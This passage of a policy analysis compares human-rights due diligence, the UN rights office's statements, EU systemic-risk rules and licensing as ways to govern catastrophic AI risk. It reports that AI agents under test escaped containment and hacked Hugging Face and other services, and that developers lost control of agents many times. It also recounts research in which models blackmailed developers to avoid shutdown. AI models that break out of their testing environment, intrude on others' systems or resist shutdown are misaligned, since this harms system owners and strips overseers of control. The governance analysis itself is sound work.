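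Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets. Katanich's *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* reports that OpenAI later said the agents had run code on dozens of servers and gained full access to one. The agents also used accounts on four other online services.

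Hugging Face disclosed the incident publicly on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the models as its own and promised to notify the owners of the other services. Accounts differ on who noticed first. OpenAI said in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control days later, and only because Hugging Face told it.

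Hugging Face, the victim, did much of the repair itself. It closed the entry points, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and advised users to replace theirs. OpenAI shut down the research prototype involved, tightened its controls and gave Hugging Face access to its models for cyber defence. Hugging Face also wanted the agents' full activity records and $100 million of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). Four days later, Hugging Face's chief executive spoke of "good conversations" with OpenAI about the computing power, as Novak (2026) reported in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*.

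Officials acted more slowly than the companies. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement in July. By early August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve evidence, according to Mack (2026), in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. California announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of the month and sued OpenAI on 16 November.

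Most of the OECD's forms of remedy appear here in some version. Rebuilding the servers was restitution, the computing power would have been compensation, OpenAI's public account was a kind of satisfaction, and shutting down the prototype was a step towards non-repetition. Strictly, though, human rights belong to people, so the rights at stake were mainly those of anyone whose personal information was in the customer datasets.

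The incident also suggested that OpenAI could not reliably contain its models, which matters to everyone exposed to a loss of control. Those people faced only a potential impact, so they were not entitled to remedy. Only a guarantee of non-repetition helps both them and Hugging Face, because measures that prevent another intrusion may also prevent something worse. This form of remedy therefore deserves more weight than compensation when an incident is a precursor to population-wide harm.

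A complaints procedure could help here too. The United Nations says that people should be able to use one without alleging a human-rights abuse, because it should pick up legitimate concerns early. A developer could accept reports of suspicious agents from server owners who have lost nothing. But outsiders can complain only about incidents they know of. According to California, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

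### Orders to stop

Two lawsuits over the incident seek court orders against OpenAI. The New York non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued on 29 September. It seeks no damages, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). To show it has standing to sue, the group argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. It also cites a California law that bars companies from using the defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

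California's case fits a shared danger better because it rests partly on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that interferes with rights held by a community or a large number of people. The attorney general brings the case for the public, so nobody has to show a special injury. California also argues that people who use internet-connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from a developer's unsafe experiments. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

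The orders California seeks matter more than the money. The state also seeks restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but the penalties would have to be vastly larger to approach the sums in Weil's proposal.

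An order to stop can prevent a harm that money could not repair, but it has limits. A judge will usually want evidence of a violation or a serious threat, so the order may come only after a first incident. It binds only the defendant, so other developers can still run the same tests. An order not to enter other people's systems does little if the company never intended its agents to do so and doesn't know how to stop them. Judges could more easily enforce an order about methods, such as a ban on testing hacking agents on any network with a route to the internet. But an order that is too broad could block useful research, including tests that find dangerous abilities before release.

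A company can also withdraw an AI system without a court order. In its AI guidance, the OECD suggests suspending systems temporarily or permanently to limit misuse. Before a suspended system returns to use, the company should test it extensively, ideally with outsiders involved, and the standard for its return should be high if it has proved capable of causing harm. If no adequate fix exists, the company should consider retiring the model or working with governments and other companies on a wider response. The OECD adds that "in extreme cases, recovery may not be possible".

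That sentence could mean that the system can never safely return to use, or that nobody can undo the damage. The OECD doesn't say which, and gives no further step for either case. A permanent shutdown may be enough if the only problem is that the system can't safely return to use, but if the damage can't be undone, the company has to suspend the system earlier, while it still has control.

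## What has the UN human rights office said about frontier AI?

The Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) advises governments and companies on how to apply the Guiding Principles. Its reports and speeches are not legally binding, but they can influence what lawmakers and companies think due diligence requires. For years the office discussed AI mainly as a source of discrimination, surveillance and disinformation. In September 2026 its head, Volker Türk, added that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. A week later he called on governments to require due diligence from the companies that build it.

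### Generative AI and specific harms

The office's B-Tech project applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies. In November 2023 it published three papers on generative AI: a foundational paper with recommendations, a taxonomy of the human rights at risk, and a review of company practice. Earlier that month, governments at the Bletchley Park summit had warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm. B-Tech started instead from human rights. *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (UN B-Tech Project, 2023) explains that this approach directs attention to specific harms to people's dignity and equality.

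The project also recommended that states and companies focus on impacts on internationally agreed human rights. If a small chance of mass death is an impact on the right to life, that recommendation covers catastrophic risks. But the phrase "specific harms" suggests a narrower scope, much like the reference to "specific people" in the commentary on Principle 18. A company could easily read B-Tech's advice as a call to look for biased answers and leaked data rather than catastrophic risks.

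The taxonomy covers ten rights, including privacy, equality before the law and the rights of the child. The heading closest to the right to life is freedom from physical and psychological harm. It could cover both an engineered pandemic and a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but a developer would need very different precautions against each.

B-Tech expected the developers of the most advanced models to carry out due diligence. It argued that this would provide an important basis for managing risk throughout the value chain, meaning all the companies that supply, build or use an AI system. The argument makes sense when harm reaches people through a product. If a model gives unreliable medical advice, its developer can correct the fault once, instead of leaving every hospital to find it separately. The argument is less relevant to a model that escapes from the developer's computers, because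 no customer is involved.

### A separate study of AI buyers

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights is a panel of independent experts that reports to the Human Rights Council. It does not speak for Türk's office, though press coverage often treats the two as one. The group's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) draws on more than 75 written submissions and covers governments and companies that buy or use AI without developing it.

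The study mostly concerns "narrow" AI, which performs a particular task, such as checking benefit claims. It does not directly address how companies develop AI, although the group notes that human-rights responsibilities apply at every stage. Loss of control was outside the study's scope, so its omission does not mean the group considers the risk unimportant.

Some of the group's criticisms of existing law still apply to frontier AI. The Council of Europe's convention, the first binding treaty on AI, lets each government decide how far to apply its measures to private companies not acting for the state. It also has exemptions for national security and defence. Frontier developers are mostly private companies, and AI-assisted biological weapons are a matter of national security, so a government could join the treaty and still leave much of the danger unregulated.

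*Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025) urged states to make human-rights due diligence mandatory in their AI rules and to set up oversight bodies. The following year, Türk made a similar request of the companies that the study had left out.

### The June 2026 study

On 18 June 2026 the office published a study of due diligence for AI, addressed to states. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* says that states' duties had received less attention than companies' responsibilities. The office wanted to clarify states' duties at every stage of an AI system's life, from design to use.

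The office's account of harm is the most useful part of its position for population-wide risks. According to CADE Project's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the office wants due diligence to detect collective, group-based and cumulative harms as well as individual ones. Suppose a bank, an employer and a welfare agency all use systems slightly biased against the same group. Each might consider its own error rate tolerable, while a family in that group loses a loan, a job and its benefits. Assessing any one system would miss most of the damage.

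The same idea could apply to several developers that each add to the chance of a catastrophe. No company's own assessment would show the total risk, but a government that can demand information from all of them could at least try to estimate it. This is a good reason to have states do part of the assessment, whether or not the office had that case in mind.

But cumulative harm differs from a small chance of disaster. A government that looked only for accumulating injuries would miss the risk of an engineered pandemic, which injures no one until it begins.

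The areas the office classified as high-risk (law enforcement, border control and migration, welfare administration, and military use) also reflect more familiar dangers. Neither summary mentions biological weapons or loss of control over AI. The right to life comes up, but in connection with governments' own use of AI, including by armed forces.

The office's recommendations are stronger than its examples might suggest. It recommends that states regulate everyone in the AI value chain, including developers, and give supervisors the power to investigate and order independent audits. It also says states should prevent companies from using excessive trade secrecy claims to block access to justice. Where nobody can effectively mitigate the risks of a particular use of AI, the office invokes the precautionary principle and recommends that states refrain from that use or prohibit it.

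This precaution is more demanding than the usual rule that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. It works best when the danger comes from deployment. For example, a faulty facial recognition system cannot misidentify anyone if police never switch it on. A ban on deployment would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents. For dangers that arise before deployment, the office's call for assessments during development matters more.

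### From Frankenstein's monster to existential risk

Türk's statements changed considerably over ten months. In November 2025, SpaceDaily reported that he saw "clear and present" threats to privacy, political participation, free expression and work. He compared unregulated AI to Frankenstein's monster.

Türk used the comparison again at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards* (Sharma, 2026) reports that, when asked about the biggest human-rights risks, he spoke of unequal access to AI and of bias in systems built by a narrow group of people. He also warned about developing "something that you don't control anymore". His example was hate speech against the Rohingya on social media in Myanmar, where people used a technology to do harm that its makers failed to prevent, rather than a machine acting against its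 makers' wishes.

That summer he addressed the UN's dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. In the UN's transcript of the session, *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, he called due diligence and impact assessments "essential". He also said human oversight required an identified person with the time, competence and authority to change or stop a system. He mentioned growing security risks from powerful AI, but not human extinction.

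The change came on 7 September in *HRC 63* (2026), Türk's speech at the opening of the Human Rights Council's session. Most of it was about wars, repression and poverty. In a short passage on AI, he sided with people in the industry who fear that the most advanced systems could be "an existential risk to humanity". He said an AI system is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off.

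The second example complicates his earlier advice, because giving someone the authority to stop a system is not enough if the system might resist or copy itself elsewhere. Developers then also need technical controls that work without its cooperation.

Gizmodo notes that his two examples were probably the Hugging Face incident and blackmail research that Anthropic published in 2025. The escape really happened, but the blackmail took place in fictional scenarios that researchers had designed to put models under pressure. The research shows that models can blackmail people, but gives little idea of how often they would do so in ordinary use.

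Türk did not describe how AI might cause an existential catastrophe or estimate how likely one was. According to Citizen Digital's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*, a spokesperson for his office later said that failures of powerful AI systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. Those dangers are serious, but far less severe than the end of humanity. The spokesperson cited the Hugging Face incident as a sign that capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards.

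Türk also did not name any AI company. Citizen Digital listed Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google after his remark about "a handful of men" with unlimited power over AI, but the outlet added those names itself.

Türk's speech adds little evidence about catastrophe, since he relied on what people in the industry had said. It matters because the UN's most senior human-rights official treated the survival of humanity as part of his job.

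### What Türk asked for

In the speech, Türk made four requests concerning catastrophic risk. He asked for "cast-iron guarantees" that AI is safe and secure, red lines agreed among the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains, independent verification, and much closer cooperation on security within the industry. He also asked governments to consider AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment, so he had not set aside the harms he stressed in February.

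He promised to write to AI companies within days, urging them to take steps within their control to reduce risks. The letter appeared on 14 September. He sent it to countries and AI developers and shared it with the media, according to The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026).

Much of the letter concerned governments. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that Türk considered voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". He called on countries that host frontier developers to do three things:

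- require companies to report serious incidents
- verify what AI systems can do
- make human-rights due diligence mandatory

He thought these few countries had a particular obligation to hold their companies to account. He wanted China and the United States to align their approaches so that neither would weaken its rules to attract or help developers. He also argued that no company should decide alone which risks the world must accept.

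Türk also welcomed Dario Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei made that call two days before the letter, so it was not a reply, and it did not commit anyone to human-rights due diligence. Türk spoke the day before Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic with a public warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by 2030. Coxon's resignation drew far more attention to the subject, but it came too late to explain why Türk raised it.

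The letter used the term "existential" more vaguely. Türk wrote of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives", and listed the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security as under threat. This makes it easier to see present harms and catastrophe as one human-rights problem, but it also complicates setting priorities, because a loss of privacy is far less severe than the death of everyone.

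### Applying due diligence or going beyond it?

Most of these requests resemble something in the Guiding Principles, but nearly all of them also go further.

| Request | Closest match in the Principles | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | States' duty to protect people from abuse by companies | A limit that holds whatever a company's own assessment concludes |
| Independent verification | Tracking and reporting (20 and 21) | Outsiders test the AI system as well as reading the company's account of it |
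| Cooperation on security | Leverage (19) | Rivals help one another without any business relationship |
| Cast-iron guarantees | Prevention and mitigation (19) | A promised result, where the Principles expect effort |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Formal reporting (21) | A legal duty to disclose particular events |
| Mandatory due diligence | Principles 17 to 21 | Legal force |

On one reading, Türk was simply applying the Principles, which have never relied on companies alone, to a new industry. Under Principle 3, states should enforce laws that require companies to respect human rights, and the commentary recommends a "smart mix" of mandatory and voluntary measures. B-Tech used the same phrase in 2023, as did the office in its June study. The commentary on Principle 21 also mentions independent verification as a way to make a company's human-rights reporting more credible.

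The Institute for Human Rights and Business has taken a similar position. In its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, it argues that AI governance will lack credibility unless it deals with major companies that refuse to take part. Due diligence cannot deal with such a company's refusal unless a government or someone else with leverage can put pressure on the company.

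The other reading is that Türk had concluded that due diligence was not enough. Under the Principles, a company assesses its own risks, decides what to do about them and explains itself afterwards. A red line takes part of that decision away from the company. If governments agreed that nobody may release a model that gives novices substantial help with biological weapons, a developer could not release one even if it had consulted widely, installed safeguards and published its findings. Türk's objection to companies deciding which risks the world must accept fits this reading well.

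His comparison with medicines does too. In both New Delhi and Geneva, he said that drugs are tested for a long time before they go on sale. A regulator can also refuse to approve a drug. But in February, Türk asked only that AI companies assess the human-rights impact of their systems when they design, launch and market them. A company could complete such an assessment, find a serious danger and go ahead anyway.

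Türk's demand for "cast-iron guarantees" is the hardest to reconcile with due diligence, which accepts that harm can occur despite a company's best efforts. No developer can guarantee that a frontier model will never help cause a catastrophe, so the demand, taken literally, would forbid frontier AI altogether. Türk also spoke of AI's potential to improve medicine, education and science, so he probably meant very strong safeguards.

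Both readings are partly right. The requests to governments for incident reporting, verification and mandatory due diligence fit the first pillar of the Principles, under which states must protect people from companies. But they go beyond the due diligence that a company carries out itself. Türk listed mandatory due diligence alongside the other two measures, which suggests that he did not expect it to replace them. The red lines draw more on the June study, in which the office recommended banning uses whose risks nobody could mitigate.

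It is unclear what the red lines would forbid or who would agree on them. A ban on releasing certain models would still let companies build and test them, whereas a ban on training would apply much earlier. Türk wanted countries in AI's supply chains to take part in the decision. That could mean the few places that make advanced chips and the equipment to produce them. But in Geneva he had said that every country is part of the AI value chain, through its data, minerals, workers or markets. On that view, countries such as Kenya and Brazil should also help draw the lines. An agreement among so many governments would take longer to reach, but it would more credibly represent the people exposed to the risk.

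## What do systemic-risk rules do differently?

The European Union already imposes binding duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. It based these duties on systemic risk, an idea from banking, rather than on human-rights due diligence.

### An idea from banking

Suppose bank A cannot repay €10 billion it borrowed from bank B, and B has only €8 billion of capital to absorb losses. B fails too and cannot pay what it owes bank C. Customers who can't tell which banks are sound withdraw their money from all of them, and even healthy banks run short of cash.

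*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the idea of systemic risk to chains of this kind, including the bank runs of the 1930s. One of the most cited definitions describes it as the risk that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to one part. After the 2008 crisis, EU law defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy.

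Systemic-risk rules protect the financial system as a whole. A regulator can make a bank hold more capital because its failure would hurt everyone else, without identifying a particular depositor who would lose her savings. Without such a rule, the bank's managers would probably hold less, since most of the damage would fall outside the bank. An AI developer worth $100 billion has the same weak incentive to prevent a disaster that would do $10 trillion in damage.

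### The definition in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the same term for something different. Hacker and colleagues find three elements in the definition in Article 3(65):

- The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.
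- It must be able to spread at scale through the value chain, for example into products that other companies build on the model.

The second element is the hardest to apply, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or produce biased answers. Hacker and colleagues conclude that a risk is specific to advanced models if it is significantly greater with them than with less advanced ones. If an attacker has a 2% chance of success with an older model and a 6% chance with the newest, the risk qualifies. If the chance is 6% with both, it doesn't, even though the newest model is equally dangerous in both cases.

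A model can therefore lose its classification when better models overtake it, even if people still use it the same way and it is just as dangerous. Hacker and colleagues would define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models, then decide separately which companies should have extra duties. This seems right, because a dangerous model is still dangerous when a small company makes it, even though a government may have good reasons to spare that company the extra duties.

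The market test is also awkward for a danger that crosses borders. A long power cut confined to Nairobi could kill many people without significantly affecting the EU market. Hacker and colleagues want to drop this test too. Until that happens, they would read "market" broadly enough to include the rights and laws that shape it.

### Which models and what duties

Under Article 51, a model qualifies as posing systemic risk if suitable technical tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

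That threshold may soon cover too many models. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led drafting of the EU's safety code said they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

Article 55 gives developers of these models four duties:

- to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
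- to assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use
- to record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- to protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack

### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 55 leaves the methods open. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof that a company has obeyed the law. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that have not signed still have the Article 55 duties and must show in some other way that they meet them.

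A developer that follows the safety chapter starts by identifying risks. It considers five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Whatever else it finds, it must always assess four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model helps someone cause an attack or accident.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
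- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The first three cover most of the population-wide risks from AI. One gap is an infrastructure failure without an attacker, such as one caused by many AI agents making the same mistake at once. A developer would have to find that risk through the broader list, which mentions critical infrastructure as an example.

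Next, the developer analyses each risk. For biological weapons, it might imagine a group with basic training using the model to find out why a pathogen won't grow. It would collect outside evidence, test the model on similar but harmless tasks, map the routes from the model's help to an outbreak, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number, a verbal score or a risk matrix.

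A risk matrix can wrongly rank a biased benefits system above a pandemic. That error matters less under systemic-risk rules, because the developer doesn't have to choose which risk to address first and must find each one acceptable separately.

To judge which risks are acceptable, the developer defines tiers of risk in advance, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the current model has reached. The developer also adds a safety margin, because tests may not reveal everything a model can do. The developer may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

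This is stricter than the UN Guiding Principles, which set no standard for how much risk may remain. But the Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, and each company writes its own standard. One developer could set its limit at models that substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, and another could set it at models that help a trained biologist make one. Both might comply if they justified their choice.

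If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it and assess it again, or keep the model off the market. The developer can reduce the risk by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, blocking certain requests or giving access only to vetted users. It must also protect the model's weights from thieves, including a team comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

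A developer does not have to meet the security commitments if a more capable model is already free to download. This version of the "someone else would do it" argument is fairly convincing, because nobody can take back weights once they are public. Still, two models with similar overall ability may differ in how much information about pathogens they can provide.

Finally, the developer reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The Office normally receives the report by the time the model is released, but doesn't have to approve it first. A developer that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one.

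Incidents have their own deadlines, which start when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

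Companies have longer to report a death than a hack, presumably because a hack can spread while they investigate.

Outside researchers get some chance to check a company's work. After release, the company should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. The company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. It publishes only summaries of its own reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

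### The dispute over fundamental rights

According to Hacker and colleagues, some negotiators of the Code wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers, while others wanted equal concern for violations of fundamental rights, which are more likely to happen now and may affect many vulnerable people. Including these violations would have made it harder for companies to predict their costs.

The result was a compromise. The Code lists fundamental rights as one of five broad types of risk, with discrimination and privacy among the examples. But fundamental rights are not among the four specified risks, apart from a limited mention under harmful manipulation. A developer must consider whether its model could discriminate on a large scale, but if it decides that this isn't a systemic risk, the Code doesn't require it to analyse the matter further.

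Hacker and colleagues regard this as a significant gap, and test the Act's definition on three harms that the specified list leaves out:

- **Discrimination:** They think it qualifies, because companies use advanced models so widely. The evidence on whether those models are more biased is mixed.
- **False answers:** These qualify less easily, because newer models make fewer mistakes. In one study of models that are now old, the rate fell from 40% with GPT-3.5 to 29% with GPT-4. But readers may be more likely to believe a fluent falsehood.
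- **Environmental damage:** They think it qualifies, since more advanced models usually need more energy and water.

There was a legal reason to keep the Code's list of specified risks short: the Act covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. A short list also makes it hard for a company to overlook the risk of a pandemic. But the choice repeats the familiar split between "safety" and "rights", even though the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the right to life.

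### Two assessments that start closer to people

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers rights more securely. Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess four kinds of systemic risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and public security; and harm to public health, children and wellbeing, including gender-based violence. The risks don't have to affect the EU market or be specific to the most advanced technology. Independent auditors must check each company's compliance at least once a year.

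In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under this law. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the investigation concerned the Grok tool and came after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared on the platform. Hacker and colleagues see the case as an example of a risk that comes from combining a model with a platform, which assessing either one alone could miss. But the law applies to platforms and search engines, so a developer whose model is not part of one has no Article 34 duties.

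Article 27 of the AI Act is closer still to human-rights due diligence. It requires public bodies and some companies to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights before they start using it. A welfare agency, for example, would have to identify the groups its system might affect and the specific harm they could suffer, and describe how it would supervise the system and handle complaints. This duty begins on 2 December 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is inviting comments on a draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

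| | AI Act, Article 55 | Digital Services Act, Article 34 | AI Act, Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Developers of the most advanced models | The largest platforms and search engines | Public bodies and some companies using high-risk AI |
| Place of fundamental rights | A broad type of risk, but not one of the Code's four specified risks | One of four mandatory categories | The purpose of the assessment |
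| Must they identify the affected groups? | No | No | Yes |
| Engineered pandemic with a model's help | Covered | Mostly outside | Outside |

A bank that scores loan applicants would learn more from an Article 27 assessment than from the Code, because it can identify the applicants. For an engineered pandemic, a list of affected groups would add useful detail, but the assessment shouldn't depend on having one.

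### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

Two American states define the danger by the number of casualties and the amount of financial damage. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

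New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar test for "critical harm", but set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That version also barred releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after she and lawmakers agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

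These definitions are more precise than the EU's about how much harm is enough, and they do not depend on comparing a model with its rivals. Like the EU's, they do not require anyone to name a victim. But they leave out damage that builds up slowly. If a biased system wrongly denied benefits to thousands of families over several years, the harm would not meet California's test, because there would be no single incident of the kind the law requires. Neither state law sets a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

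### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's duties. It can demand documents, gain access to models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with annual sales of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

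A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. While lawmakers were still negotiating the package, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that such a delay would not directly affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. On 11 September, a spokesman for the Commission warned that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

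In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Uuk reports that the Commission has since asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards.

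The investigation may show whether the Act covers testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the tests are therefore not covered. The wording supports this reading if a company never releases the prototype. The lawyers' case is weaker for new versions of a model already on the market, since Article 55 also covers risks from development. If the lawyers are right about prototypes, the Act doesn't cover a stage at which people could lose control of AI.

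The Office also has few people to check what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The people who led the Code's drafting had supported expanding the Office's safety unit to 100.

### A danger with no named victim

Article 55 applies to a developer even when a danger affects everyone and nobody in particular. The AI Office can act without a victim. Any person or organisation can report a suspected violation to it, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The Dutch and Tahitian complainants had no such route in the nuclear cases. A person who reports a concern about a model does not have to show that she is in more danger than her neighbours, or that a disaster is imminent.

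Unlike human-rights due diligence, the rules don't require a developer to identify victims or consult the people at risk. The Code lists surveys and community consultations as ways to gather information, but a developer can choose other methods. It could assess pandemic risk without asking a nurses' union about protective equipment, or people in Kenya whether they accept the risk. Leaving these groups out makes the assessment manageable, but the company then decides how much danger other people should face.

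The Code deals better with uncertain odds. Capability tiers let a developer act before anyone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and the drafters recommend precaution where scientific evidence is incomplete. But the developer chooses the tiers and runs many of the tests itself. In an open letter described by Uuk, campaigners and researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify test results and how much computing power was used.

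Although these rules take their name from banking, they still handle shared responsibility poorly. Each developer assesses its own model, so five developers could each accept a 1% chance of catastrophe while the total came close to 5%. Hacker and colleagues also warn that models with similar training data or designs could fail together. The AI Office is well placed to look for such connections because it receives reports from many companies, but Article 55 sets no limit on the combined risk from those companies' models.

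The duties begin before anyone is hurt, which helps with harm that nobody can repair, but they do little for people who are injured. A complaint to the AI Office can lead to an investigation but not to compensation, and fines go to the EU budget. Victims have to use other laws, such as the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They would still have to connect their injury to a defective product, and the company might not have enough money to pay them.

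## Would licensing before release work better?

Human-rights due diligence lets a company go ahead with a risky activity while it works on the dangers. Under licensing, nobody may begin until a public authority has approved the activity. The EU's Code falls between the two, because a developer must judge a model's risks acceptable before releasing it but doesn't need anyone else to agree.

In its AI guidance, the OECD calls due diligence "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement". Companies don't have to fix every problem immediately, and the OECD expects more of large companies than of small ones. The guidance comes closest to blocking a release when it advises companies to "cease development and deployment" if "significant adverse impacts are imminent or severe harms are actually occurring", until they can manage the risks well enough. Each company decides for itself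 whether this advice applies.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates dangers from work. According to its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, governments normally reserve licensing for activities that could expose large numbers of people to high risks if badly managed, such as making explosives or running nuclear plants. Frontier AI fits that description if the evidence on biological weapons or loss of control is good enough. Britain also licenses some adventure trips for young people, after four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993. Deaths on such trips were rare, but the public expected a very high standard of care.

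### Tolerable risk for people who never agreed to it

A licensing authority has to decide how much danger other people should face. HSE divides risks into three bands. It rules out an activity in the top band whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. It usually requires no further reduction of risks in the bottom band, which it calls broadly acceptable. A risk in the middle band is tolerable only if the company has made it "as low as reasonably practicable".

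| HSE guideline | Yearly chance |
|---|---|
| Most a worker should face | 1 in 1,000 risk of death |
| Most a member of the public should face | 1 in 10,000 risk of death |
| Broadly acceptable for anyone | 1 in 1,000,000 risk of death |
| Most for an accident killing 50 or more people at one major site | 1 in 5,000 chance of the accident |

"Reasonably practicable" means that a company must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn document for inspectors of chemical sites, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. It also mentioned a suggestion that costs could reach up to ten times the benefits before becoming grossly disproportionate. On those figures, a plant near the top of the middle band might have to spend up to £16.5 million on a measure expected to save one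 life.

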